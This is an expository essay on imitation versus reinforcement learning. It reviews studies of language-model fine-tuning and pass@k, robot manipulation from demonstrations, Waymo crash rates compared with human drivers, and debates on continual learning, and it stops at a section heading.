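For language models, the closest equivalent of an expert demonstrator is often a stronger model. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned smaller open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the imitating models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But tests of factual knowledge, programming and other skills showed little or no improvement on tasks that the copied answers did not cover well. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style without acquiring its knowledge. Starting with a more capable base model helped much more than adding more copied answers.

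Copying did work for narrower goals. When Gudibande and colleagues trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers to one type of factual question, the models improved on that type. Their criticism therefore applies mainly to the hope that a broad sample of good answers will give a weak model a strong model's general ability.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In one task, a model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, the instructions said they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In another task, the model had to follow directions through a city. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right".

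| Accuracy under the changed rule | Before this training | After more supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

During training, "a king is worth 10" and "a card is worth whatever the instructions say" gave the same answers, so nothing in the training distinguished the two rules. The same ambiguity was present in reinforcement learning but did less damage, plausibly because supervised fine-tuning pushes the model toward exact answers that someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already gives. The improvement in the card game was small, though, and a fine-tuning set that used several rules for the cards could have taught the model to take their values from the instructions.

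The model also needed some supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning could work, because at first it did not give answers in a form the scoring program could check. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) likewise describes examples as establishing the format and initial behavior, and reward as helping the model generalize.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on example answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), the training program for the DeepSeek-R1 models checked whether the final answer was right and whether the output had the required format, but did not evaluate the reasoning. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high school students, rose from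 15.6 to 71.0 percent. The model also began to check its own work and try other approaches without any examples chosen to teach this.

"Zero" means something different in R1-Zero than in AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games. R1-Zero had been pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing, including mathematics and people's corrections of their own mistakes. Its solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so for the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company began with a few thousand worked examples.

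### Success within many attempts

R1-Zero's improvement could mean that it learned to solve new problems, or that it became more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish the two with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

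A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a pass@1 of 1 percent and a pass@256 of 92 percent. In practice, nobody knows $p$, so researchers make $n$ attempts, count the number $c$ that succeed, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

For example, if one of ten attempts succeeded, a random five of the ten would include it half the time, so pass@5 is 50 percent.

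Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, while lowering its average pass@256, the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a model solves one problem in 10 percent of attempts and another in 2 percent. Afterward, it solves the first in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 6 to 45 percent, but its average pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100 to 50 percent.

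Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, changed as it trained on 2,000 mathematics problems. The new problems came from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
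|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once, and a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as developers then used it, made models better at finding solutions they could already reach but did not give them new ways to reason. The training shown in the table did not use a KL penalty, so the penalty did not cause this result.

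A model that makes hundreds of attempts may get some answers right by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the problems it solved least often. They found valid reasoning at least once for 24 of 25 such problems in a set of school mathematics questions, and for five of six in the AIME. Programming problems gave similar results, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

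They also examined a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on long solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1. It solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. In this case, imitation extended what the model could do, while reinforcement learning did not. This result is compatible with that of Gudibande and colleagues because the training examples differed. The DeepSeek-R1 solutions concentrated on reasoning and spelled out every step, whereas Gudibande's imitation models were trained on short answers on all sorts of subjects, many of which depended on facts the models had not learned.

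### Whether reward creates new ability

Several experiments have since found exceptions. Qu describes a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, who taught a model two functions, $f$ and $g$, but never showed it how to compute $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning taught it to combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings. Qu also cites Bansal and colleagues (2026), who applied reinforcement learning to models partway through pretraining. The models improved both when given one attempt (pass@1) and when given more. When the researchers did supervised fine-tuning first, as developers usually do, reinforcement learning mainly made the models concentrate on fewer answers.

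Cai and colleagues tried to teach models to solve problems on which every attempt had failed. They tested five open models, with 256 attempts per problem. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems, then continued with reinforcement learning. The model rarely solved half of these problems, and the other half were slightly too hard for it. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while the combined method raised it by 9.8 points. The retrained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the base models had not solved, but failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

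The results behind these averages varied widely between models. On the 2025 AIME, ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 from 12 to 37 percent, slightly more than the combined method did. On the 2024 AIME, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's pass@256 from 53 to 37 percent. Each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem accounts for more than 3 percentage points. Still, the Qwen3-8B result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that reward never widens the range of problems a model can solve. The combined method's gains came from demonstrations and reward together, so they don't show that reward alone can do the same.

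In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled what their models knew by inventing an arithmetic in which arbitrary symbols replaced the numbers. In some problems, the models were given a starting number and a list of operations and had to find the result. In others, they were given the result and had to find the starting number. One group of models was fine-tuned on examples solved only by working forward through the operations, a second on examples solved by working backward, and a third on a mixture. Each group then solved about 80 percent of short problems.

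The models then diverged under reinforcement learning on longer problems. The forward-only models leveled off at about 60 percent and the backward-only models at about 50 percent, while the models that had seen both methods reached at least 95 percent. These models learned which method suited which problem and became more accurate at carrying it out. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge. Their model was small and the task artificial, but the result shows that the variety of demonstrations can matter a lot even when models look equally good before reinforcement learning.

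Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the token choices that explain why reinforcement learning improves accuracy. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10.0 percent of 120 AIME problems at pass@1, and a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19.3 percent. The researchers then had the base model write solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4 percent of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4 percent, about nine-tenths of the full improvement. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised it to 13.2 percent.

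These results support the view that much of the ability was already in the base model, which wrote 96 percent of the tokens. But the solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the other 4 percent is around 250 choices in each, and every choice affects what the base model writes next. The researchers also tried a method that favors answers the base model already assigns high probability to, but it did not produce the improvement on these problems. Reinforcement learning had therefore used information about which answers were right to change some of the model's tendencies, rather than only strengthening them.

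The substitution also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixed approach solved 67.5 percent of the problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model. Running both models at every step takes a lot of compute, so Zhang and colleagues present this as a way to study the improvement rather than a practical method. The result suggests that the loss of variety is a side effect of current training and isn't necessary for higher accuracy.

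Qu argues that the answer to this dispute depends on what the base model can already do. Reward can make complete solutions common if the model sometimes produces them, but it may have nothing to reinforce if the model has every separate skill and never combines them. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some versions could carry out each step reliably but failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution in training. A modest number of examples of the combination was enough for reinforcement learning to start working. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that rewarding separate skills was not enough to teach models to combine them, and that training on the combined tasks worked better. If the separate skills are missing too, the model needs more examples or further pretraining before reward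 can help.

The disagreement is also partly about what counts as a new ability. A base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@256 of about 2.5 percent, so most tests of 256 attempts would find no solution. Reinforcement learning could raise the model's success rate on a single attempt to 69 percent, according to the formula for the best policy with $\beta$ at 0.1. A researcher tracing the solution's origin can say that the base model could already produce it, but for a user with time for only one attempt, the model has gained an ability.

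## Robots and vehicles compared with human operators

In physical work, the success rate on a single attempt matters most. A language model can easily attempt a problem hundreds of times, but a robot that drops most of the cups it picks up is useless. It is also easier to judge what copying contributes with robots, because a few known people record the demonstrations on purpose, and researchers can ask the same people to do the task through the same controls.

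### How many demonstrations one skill takes

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained four policies to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. One operator recorded the demonstrations by teleoperation on an SO-101, a robot arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. Each demonstration lasted about 17 seconds, so 100 of them amount to less than half an hour of recording. An attempt succeeded if the green ball was in the basket within 30 seconds.

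Two of the policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy, learned to control the arm from these demonstrations alone. The other two, SmolVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, had already trained on data from other robots. Each success rate below comes from 20 to 50 attempts.

| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 | SmolVLA | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3% | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| 25 | 28% | 70% | 10% | 30% |
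| 50 | 45% | 68% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 75% | 35% | 20% |
| 200 | 88% | 73% | 38% | 40% |

ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts with 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 with 100. With 12, it usually closed its gripper beside the ball. With 25 or 50, it usually reached the ball but often lost it, and with 100 it rarely missed or lost it. π0.5 was far ahead at first, reaching the ball in 27 of 40 attempts after 12 demonstrations, while ACT reached it in 6 of 60. But π0.5 had already learned from many demonstrations on other robots, so its performance relied on far more than 12 human examples.

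The results for larger datasets are harder to interpret. Cowling trained each policy for a fixed number of steps, so a policy with 200 demonstrations was trained on each camera frame about one-seventeenth as often as one with 12. π0.5 may have stopped improving because it needed longer training. ACT's lead at 100 and 200 demonstrations could also be partly chance. When Cowling tested the same trained policy twice on the same ten arrangements of balls, the two scores differed by two successes on average.

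The training method mattered as much as the number of demonstrations. Cowling first fine-tuned π0.5 by training added parameters equal to 0.07 percent of the model, and that version succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts. Cowling then trained about 17 percent of the model's parameters for the version in the table, which succeeded in 130 of 200 attempts.

Two of the policies also learned to stay still at the start, which the operator had not meant to teach. The recordings typically began with almost three seconds before the operator moved. Diffusion Policy never started moving in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the pauses from its training data, it failed to start in only 15 of 150 attempts, and the table shows these later results. SmolVLA trained on the uncut recordings and failed to start in 94 of 200 attempts, which explains much of its low score. A person watching the same recordings would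 probably have assumed that the operator was getting ready. ACT and π0.5 also trained on the uncut recordings but always started, and Cowling cannot fully explain the difference.

### One demonstration for each of 1,000 tasks

In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm 1,000 tasks with one demonstration each. Recording the demonstrations took 17 hours, about a minute per task. Earlier systems had averaged 175 to 250 demonstrations per task. Their method, MT3, needed only one because its designers built in much of what other policies have to learn.

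MT3 divides a task into two phases. In the first, the robot moves its hand to a suitable starting position near an object, and the exact path doesn't matter. In the second, it manipulates the object, and the motion has to be precise. The demonstrator records only the second phase. When someone later asks the robot to do a task, MT3 works as follows:

1. An existing vision program finds the named object in a camera image that includes depth.
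2. MT3 selects the stored demonstrations of the requested skill, then picks the one whose object is most similar in shape and position.
3. It estimates how the object has moved or turned since that demonstration, and moves the hand's starting position in the same way.
4. The robot replays the recorded hand motion without checking the camera again.

The third step is a short calculation:

$$T_{\text{new}} = \Delta\,T_{\text{demo}}$$

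Here $T_{\text{demo}}$ is the position and orientation of the hand when the recorded motion began, and $\Delta$ is the shift and rotation that moves the object from its old place to its new one. If a mug has turned by 30 degrees, the hand's starting position turns with it. A network trained by behavior cloning would have to learn this relationship from demonstrations with the mug at many angles.

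The robot succeeded in 78.25 percent of 2,000 attempts at the tasks it had been shown and 68 percent of 200 attempts at tasks with new objects. It treated each new object as if it were the most similar one in its memory. This works for a new mug with its handle in the usual place, but less well for a kettle, because the method compares overall shapes and may overlook the spout, leaving the robot facing the wrong way. Plugs and small keys were difficult because they require millimeter precision, and a robot that doesn't look again can't correct a small error. Folding cloth has a similar problem, since the right motion depends on how the cloth responds.

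Each of the 1,000 tasks was a single interaction with one object, such as grasping a mug or wiping a window, so picking up a ball and placing it in a basket would count as two tasks. Many of the tasks were variations on the same skill, and 31 broad skills, such as opening, inserting and folding, covered all 1,000.

Dreczkowski and colleagues also compared MT3 with behavior cloning on a smaller set of tasks. MT3 did better with three demonstrations per task than a single behavior cloning policy did with 50. However, behavior cloning improved faster between 10 and 50 demonstrations, and the researchers expect it to overtake MT3 with enough data. MT3's assumptions help it learn from few demonstrations but limit how much it gains from more, because it can only choose among stored motions, while a trained network can combine what it has learned from many demonstrations.

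### Skilled and unskilled demonstrators

How well a robot learns depends on who recorded the demonstrations as well as how many there are. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied this in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, using a set of tasks and recordings now known as robomimic. In one simulated task, two robot arms had to pass a hammer from a closed container to a bin. A policy that learned from camera images succeeded 72 percent of the time after training on 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator, but 42 percent after training on 300 by six operators of mixed ability.

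The researchers also divided the six operators by skill. In the task below, the robot had to pick up a square nut and fit it over a rod. The policies received the exact positions of the objects instead of images, and one had a memory of earlier moments.

| Demonstrations | Policy without memory | Policy with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 by two inexperienced operators | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 by two experienced operators | 58.7% | 66.0% |
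| All 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |

With the same number of demonstrations, both policies did much better when they copied the experienced operators. Adding the inexperienced operators' recordings made the policy without memory worse and the one with memory better. This may be because a policy with memory can use the last few seconds to identify which style of movement it is following, while a policy without memory blends the styles. Mandlekar and colleagues reported each policy's best success rate at any point in training, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

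### From imitation to practice in RL-100

Better operators can improve a policy that copies them, but even skilled operators hesitate and make mistakes. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore used demonstrations only as a starting point. Their robots learned eight tasks in three stages. A policy first copied demonstrations that people had recorded by teleoperation. It then improved through several rounds of offline reinforcement learning, in which the robot made a batch of attempts and the policy learned from the recordings afterward. The researchers used an estimate based on the recorded data to decide whether to accept each change to the policy. Finally, in online reinforcement learning, the policy learned from new attempts as the robot made them.

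For every task except block pushing, a person watched the robot and pressed a key when it succeeded, which gave the policy a reward of 1. Small penalties discouraged slow or jerky movements. In block pushing, the reward depended mainly on how close the block was to its target position.

Both reinforcement learning stages used a standard objective that limits how much the policy can change in one update. For an action with score $A$, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected, the policy maximizes

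$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a good action earns no further credit in that update once its probability has risen by 20 percent. The KL penalty on language models also restrains change, but it measures the distance from the original imitator. On a real robot, small updates also reduce the risk that a skill will suddenly collapse.

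The table shows success rates after each stage for policies given the scene as a set of 3D points. Most of the rates are based on 50 attempts each.

| Task | Imitation | After offline reinforcement learning | After online reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into position | 64% | 90% | 100% |
| Bowling on a table | 80% | 88% | 100% |
| Pouring | 48% | 92% | 100% |
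| Folding a towel | 68% | 94% | 100% |
| Unscrewing | 70% | 94% | 100% |
| Juicing an orange: placing | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Juicing an orange: removal | 76% | 86% | 100% |
| Folding a box | 48% | 96% | 100% |
| **Average** | **67.8%** | **91.8%** | **100%** |

An imitation policy that used ordinary camera images succeeded only 45.3 percent of the time on average. A policy that succeeds in all 50 attempts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent. The evidence is stronger for towel folding, where a faster version of the final policy succeeded in all 250 attempts.

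People recorded 804 demonstrations in 12.5 hours, and the robots then made about 7,000 attempts of their own over 85 hours. The comparison between stages therefore doesn't show what another 85 hours of demonstrations would have achieved. Cowling's results suggest that more demonstrations can help a lot, since ACT's success rate doubled when the number of demonstrations rose from 50 to 100. But extra demonstrations would have required much more of the operators' time.

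The final policies also worked under some conditions that were not part of their training. They averaged 90 percent success on variations such as pouring water instead of nuts, and 96 percent when people pulled at the towel or pushed the block during the task. With a new container, pouring succeeded only 60 percent of the time, even after one to three hours of extra training.

### Robots against their operators

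Lei and colleagues compared the robot's speed with that of human operators on the block-pushing task. In the time the robot took to succeed 20 times, the expert who had recorded its demonstrations succeeded 17 times and a beginner 13 times, so the robot was about 18 percent faster than the expert. In tabletop bowling, the robot succeeded in all 25 attempts, compared with 14 of 25 for human players. Reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of this advantage because, unlike imitation, it rewarded finishing quickly.

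Both operators in the block-pushing comparison were controlling a robot, which is much harder than using their own hands. Lei and colleagues note that teleoperation delays what the operator sees and does, and encourages slow, cautious movements. In Yamaguchi's mug experiment, novices using the ordinary display of a simulated robot hand failed almost half the time to put a mug in a box, which people would almost never fail to do by hand. Beating a teleoperator is therefore a much lower standard than beating a person who pushes the block by hand.

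Physical Intelligence has made a similar comparison for π0.7, a more recent model than the one Cowling tested. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company says that π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms in 80 percent of attempts, although it had no recordings of those arms folding anything, and that this matched expert teleoperators trying the task on those arms for the first time. The result does not show that π0.7 folds shirts as well as the operators could after practice with the arms, let alone by hand.

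### Learning from human video

Teleoperation is slow to record, whereas video of people using their hands is plentiful. But the video contains no motor commands for a robot, and a person's hand moves differently from a gripper. In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced each hand movement to the position and angle of the wrist and how far the hand was closed, which a robot can reproduce. They then used human video to train three models: a policy that proposes actions, a dynamics model that predicts their effects, and a value model that estimates how close a scene is to success.

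The value model learns from videos and robot attempts that end in success or failure. For a moment $t$ in a sequence that ends at $T$, its target is

$$V_t = \gamma^{T-t}\,r_T$$

where $r_T$ is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a moment 100 steps before success has a value of about 0.37, and the last moment has a value of 1.

The researchers next trained the dynamics and value models on some robot data, including failures that human videos rarely show. They also fine-tuned the policy on a small set of teleoperated demonstrations of each task. The robot then practiced, and when it failed, the system went back to moments in the recording where the robot might still have recovered. For each moment, the system found a similar one from a successful attempt and used it to generate several alternative actions suited to the current scene.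 The dynamics model predicted the result of each action, the value model scored the results, and the best action became a new training example.

This method resembles DAgger, but models supply the corrections instead of an expert. Its success rate averaged 81 percent across seven tasks on two robots, compared with 40 percent for behavior cloning on the same demonstrations. Choosing specific corrections for real failures was also more useful than just adding imagined practice. On five of the tasks, the method reached 85.3 percent, while an alternative that used the same models to generate imagined attempts and keep the promising ones reached 70.7 percent.

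No expert corrected the robot during this practice, but people had provided the videos and initial demonstrations. The project's web page, *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also reports results for π0.5, whose pretraining included far more robot data. Ordinary fine-tuning brought π0.5 to 62.7 percent, and adding the corrections raised it to 88.0 percent. The policy that started from human video came close to that, which suggests that video can replace much of the robot data if the robot also learns from its own mistakes.

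### Company claims and unfamiliar homes

In both outside tests of π0.5, the model succeeded in roughly two thirds of attempts after fine-tuning on demonstrations alone. Cowling measured 65 percent across all dataset sizes, and Chen and colleagues measured 62.7 percent on other tasks. Physical Intelligence has since developed newer models, and it announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) that customers could upload their own robot data and fine-tune the latest ones. The company's own assessment is that the newest model needs less data and is more capable.

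Physical Intelligence's boldest claim for π0.7 is that it can combine skills from different demonstrations to perform new tasks. Its main example is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, which the model failed to do on its own but managed when a person gave it step-by-step instructions. The company found only two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with some recordings from a public dataset. The Decoder points out that a video from that dataset shows a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very similar to the supposedly new task. The company considers those recordings quite different, but accepts that its dataset is too large and varied to be certain which tasks are new.

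Homes are a harder test because each has its own furniture, lighting and objects. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports results that the robot maker Figure published in September 2026 for its Helix 2.5 model. Humanoid robots tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes where they had not trained, and completed the whole task in 56 percent of trials. A version without pretraining on Figure's large dataset of human behavior did so in 9 percent. The company says the task-specific data and other training conditions were the same for both versions.

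The difference between 9 and 56 percent is among the clearest estimates of how much a broad set of human examples helps, but it comes from the company that sells the robots. Even if it is accurate, an average adult could do far better than 56 percent in a stranger's living room. Another company, 1X, is taking orders for a home robot called NEO and lets owners schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated chores.

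### Cars compared with average drivers

Driving provides much more real-world performance data, and failures have more serious consequences. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu and colleagues trained driving policies on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities. Policies that only imitated people did well in ordinary traffic but less well in dangerous situations, which the recordings seldom included. The researchers then added reinforcement learning in simulation, with penalties for collisions and leaving the road. In the most difficult situations, the combined method had over 38 percent fewer failures than imitation alone.

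Copying human drivers is not enough because recordings of their driving contain few dangerous situations. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about four police-reportable crashes per million miles, so 100,000 miles of recordings would contain less than one on average. Near misses are more common but still rare. With reinforcement learning, the policy can practice such situations in a simulator that creates them without hurting anyone.

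Waymo, which took part in that research, now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its paper does not describe the whole system in those cars, which also relies on detailed maps, cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers). The taxis do not rely on imitation alone, so their safety record cannot show how much human examples contributed.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports that in five metropolitan areas they had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the areas where it operates, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 82 percent reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes with injuries, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,030. Waymo says its human benchmark includes crashes regardless of who was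 at fault.

Waymo calculated those figures itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organization funded by insurers, reached a similar result with older data. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the taxis had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* adds that crashes with injuries were 81 percent less frequent. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively few miles.

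The two groups drove under different conditions. Jacobs notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 percent of crashes involving human drivers. Slower traffic may explain some of the difference in injuries. The average human driver is also a lower standard than a careful driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

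Waymo's taxis could therefore crash less often than the average human driver without driving better than an attentive person. A car that always drives like an attentive person avoids the lapses that raise the human crash rate, much as a chess model at a low temperature can avoid the occasional blunders of the players it learned from. To find out whether the taxis also outperform careful drivers, researchers would need the crash rate of sober, alert people on the same streets at the same times of day.

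## Learning new lessons after training ends

A taxi driver who moves to a new city keeps getting better at driving there for years, without anyone recording demonstrations or scheduling more training. This is continual learning, which happens during use and lasts afterward. Language models mostly lack it. Developers usually fix a model's parameters, or weights, before release, and nothing the model works out in a conversation changes them. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that models had produced so little economic value outside programming because they lacked necessary abilities, not because companies were slow to adopt them. He quoted Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who had asked how skilled immigrants manage to fit into an economy immediately.

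### What a trained model can do instead

A model with fixed weights can still learn from its context, the text it is currently processing, which researchers call in-context learning. Lake and Baroni's network learned what "dax" meant from examples in its input. A transformer stores intermediate results for each token and can use them when processing later tokens, so a correction early in a conversation can affect every answer that follows.

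A model keeps what it learns from text in its context only while the text stays there, and the results it stores for that text take up memory in proportion to the text's length. At two bytes per number, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes. If the model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, every token adds about 0.33 megabytes, so the stored results outgrow the weights after about 430,000 tokens. Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for other businesses, calls today's models amnesiacs because once the context is full, they start over with only a summary and lose anything it leaves out.

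A model can also write notes to a file or database and look them up later. If a user mentions a favorite color, the model can record it and find it months later. Notes last as long as someone keeps the file, but the model has to record the right thing, search for it at the right moment and understand it when it comes back. In the discussion below Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one user of Anthropic's Claude described how this can fail. The user said Claude seemed to learn book-length texts as well as a person would when it read them straight through, but when it could only consult them, it performed like someone who owned the book but hadn't read it.

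Further training changes the weights, so the lesson takes up no room in the context and lasts until more training alters it. But training on a new task can ruin performance on an old one, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2025) points out that a network that forgets this way can typically do both tasks well if it trains on them together, so a lack of capacity is not usually the cause. The loss for the new task has no term for the old one, so training changes parameters that the old task depended on. Mixing in old examples helps, but for a language model the old examples are an enormous body of text. Baseten argues that remembering gets harder the more general the model has to remain, which would make continual learning easier for a specialized model.

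Engineers can limit the change to a small addition. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a weight matrix $W$ stays as it was and the model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, $B$ might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ might have 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then adjusts about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A commenter on Byrnes's post mentioned Doc-to-LoRA, a system Sakana AI presented in February 2026. It uses a second network to produce such an addition almost instantly, without the usual training. Another commenter said that the additions in current use are too small to hold a new field of knowledge, but that larger ones might.

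Developers also collect records of what happened to one model and use them to train the next. Later models can learn from the mistakes of earlier ones this way, but people choose the lessons and each round takes months.

### Sutton on goals and surprise

Sutton told Patel that a machine should learn from experience, by doing things and seeing what happens, whereas a language model learns from records of a situation and what a person did in it. This objection to language models does not depend on whether babies imitate. Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, had argued for learning from experience in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*.

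According to Sutton, a model trained this way has no goal, because predicting the next token does not change anything in the world. Without a goal, no answer is better than any other, so nothing that happens during use can show whether the model said the right thing. He also denies that a model can be surprised in any way that matters. It will give a sensible guess if asked what a user will say next, but it does not adjust if the user says something else, and Sutton holds that it would have to adjust to learn from the event.

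Patel answered that models do adjust within a context. A model working on a mathematics problem may write that its approach is wrong and try another. He also described imitation as a prior, a starting point that lets a model get some answers right so that it can improve from experience. Reinforcement learning supports this point, since a model needs some successes to learn from. Sutton replied that a prior has to be a belief about something one can check, and that copying text gives nothing to check it against.

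But Sutton accepts that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He thinks mathematics is a special case because it is mostly calculation, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. This concession weakens his claim about goals, because developers now train leading models with rewards for much more than proofs. The claim fits pretraining and supervised fine-tuning better than it fits the finished models.

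He also appealed to history. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that make better use of growing computing power. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be harmful, but that in practice researchers become attached to it and others overtake them. AlphaGo Zero fits this pattern, but AlphaStar, which relied on human games throughout its training, fits it less well.

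His point about surprise is correct for the weights of a released model, but engineers choose to freeze those weights, and imitation learning doesn't require this. Showing that imitation itself is the obstacle would require explaining why copying people who learn does not produce a system that learns.

### Copying a learner without its learning

Byrnes imagines an imitator that watches a deep Q-network, a reinforcement learning program from 2013, learn to play the Atari game Breakout. The program starts with random moves and improves over a million steps. Engineers then freeze the imitator's weights and let it continue playing. Over the next 10 million moves, the deep Q-network would keep improving until it played far better than anything the imitator had seen. Byrnes predicts that the frozen imitator would not improve in this way.

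The teacher improves because code updates its weights millions of times in response to experience, with each update building on earlier ones. The frozen imitator would have to reproduce this whole process in its activations, the temporary results it computes as it runs. An ideal predictor that considered every possible program could find the teacher's learning algorithm and run it, but a transformer can only learn what a transformer can compute with fixed weights. Byrnes thinks a long learning process of a different kind is far beyond what it can compute this way.

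Byrnes applies the same reasoning to a person called Joe. A language model can imitate how Joe writes now and how he would write after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. But Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the learning in between in a way that would carry over to someone who spends years developing a field absent from the training data.

Byrnes allows that future models might match what a group of brilliant people could learn in a minute, and he cites work by von Oswald and colleagues (2022) on how in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates. But his claim is about what the group would know after 100 years in a sealed building, by which time it would have invented new sciences.

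Byrnes's most concrete test is a thought experiment, which nobody has run in practice. Developers would remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data. They would then put linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask questions that go beyond what the books say. Byrnes predicts the model would fail, because nearly every sentence in such a book connects one unfamiliar concept to another. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, each building only on the ones before, so it has few steps in which to work through the chain. A student would need weeks or months, but her brain would change along the way, so a sentence that meant nothing to her at first might make sense days later.

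### Whether notes can replace changes to the weights

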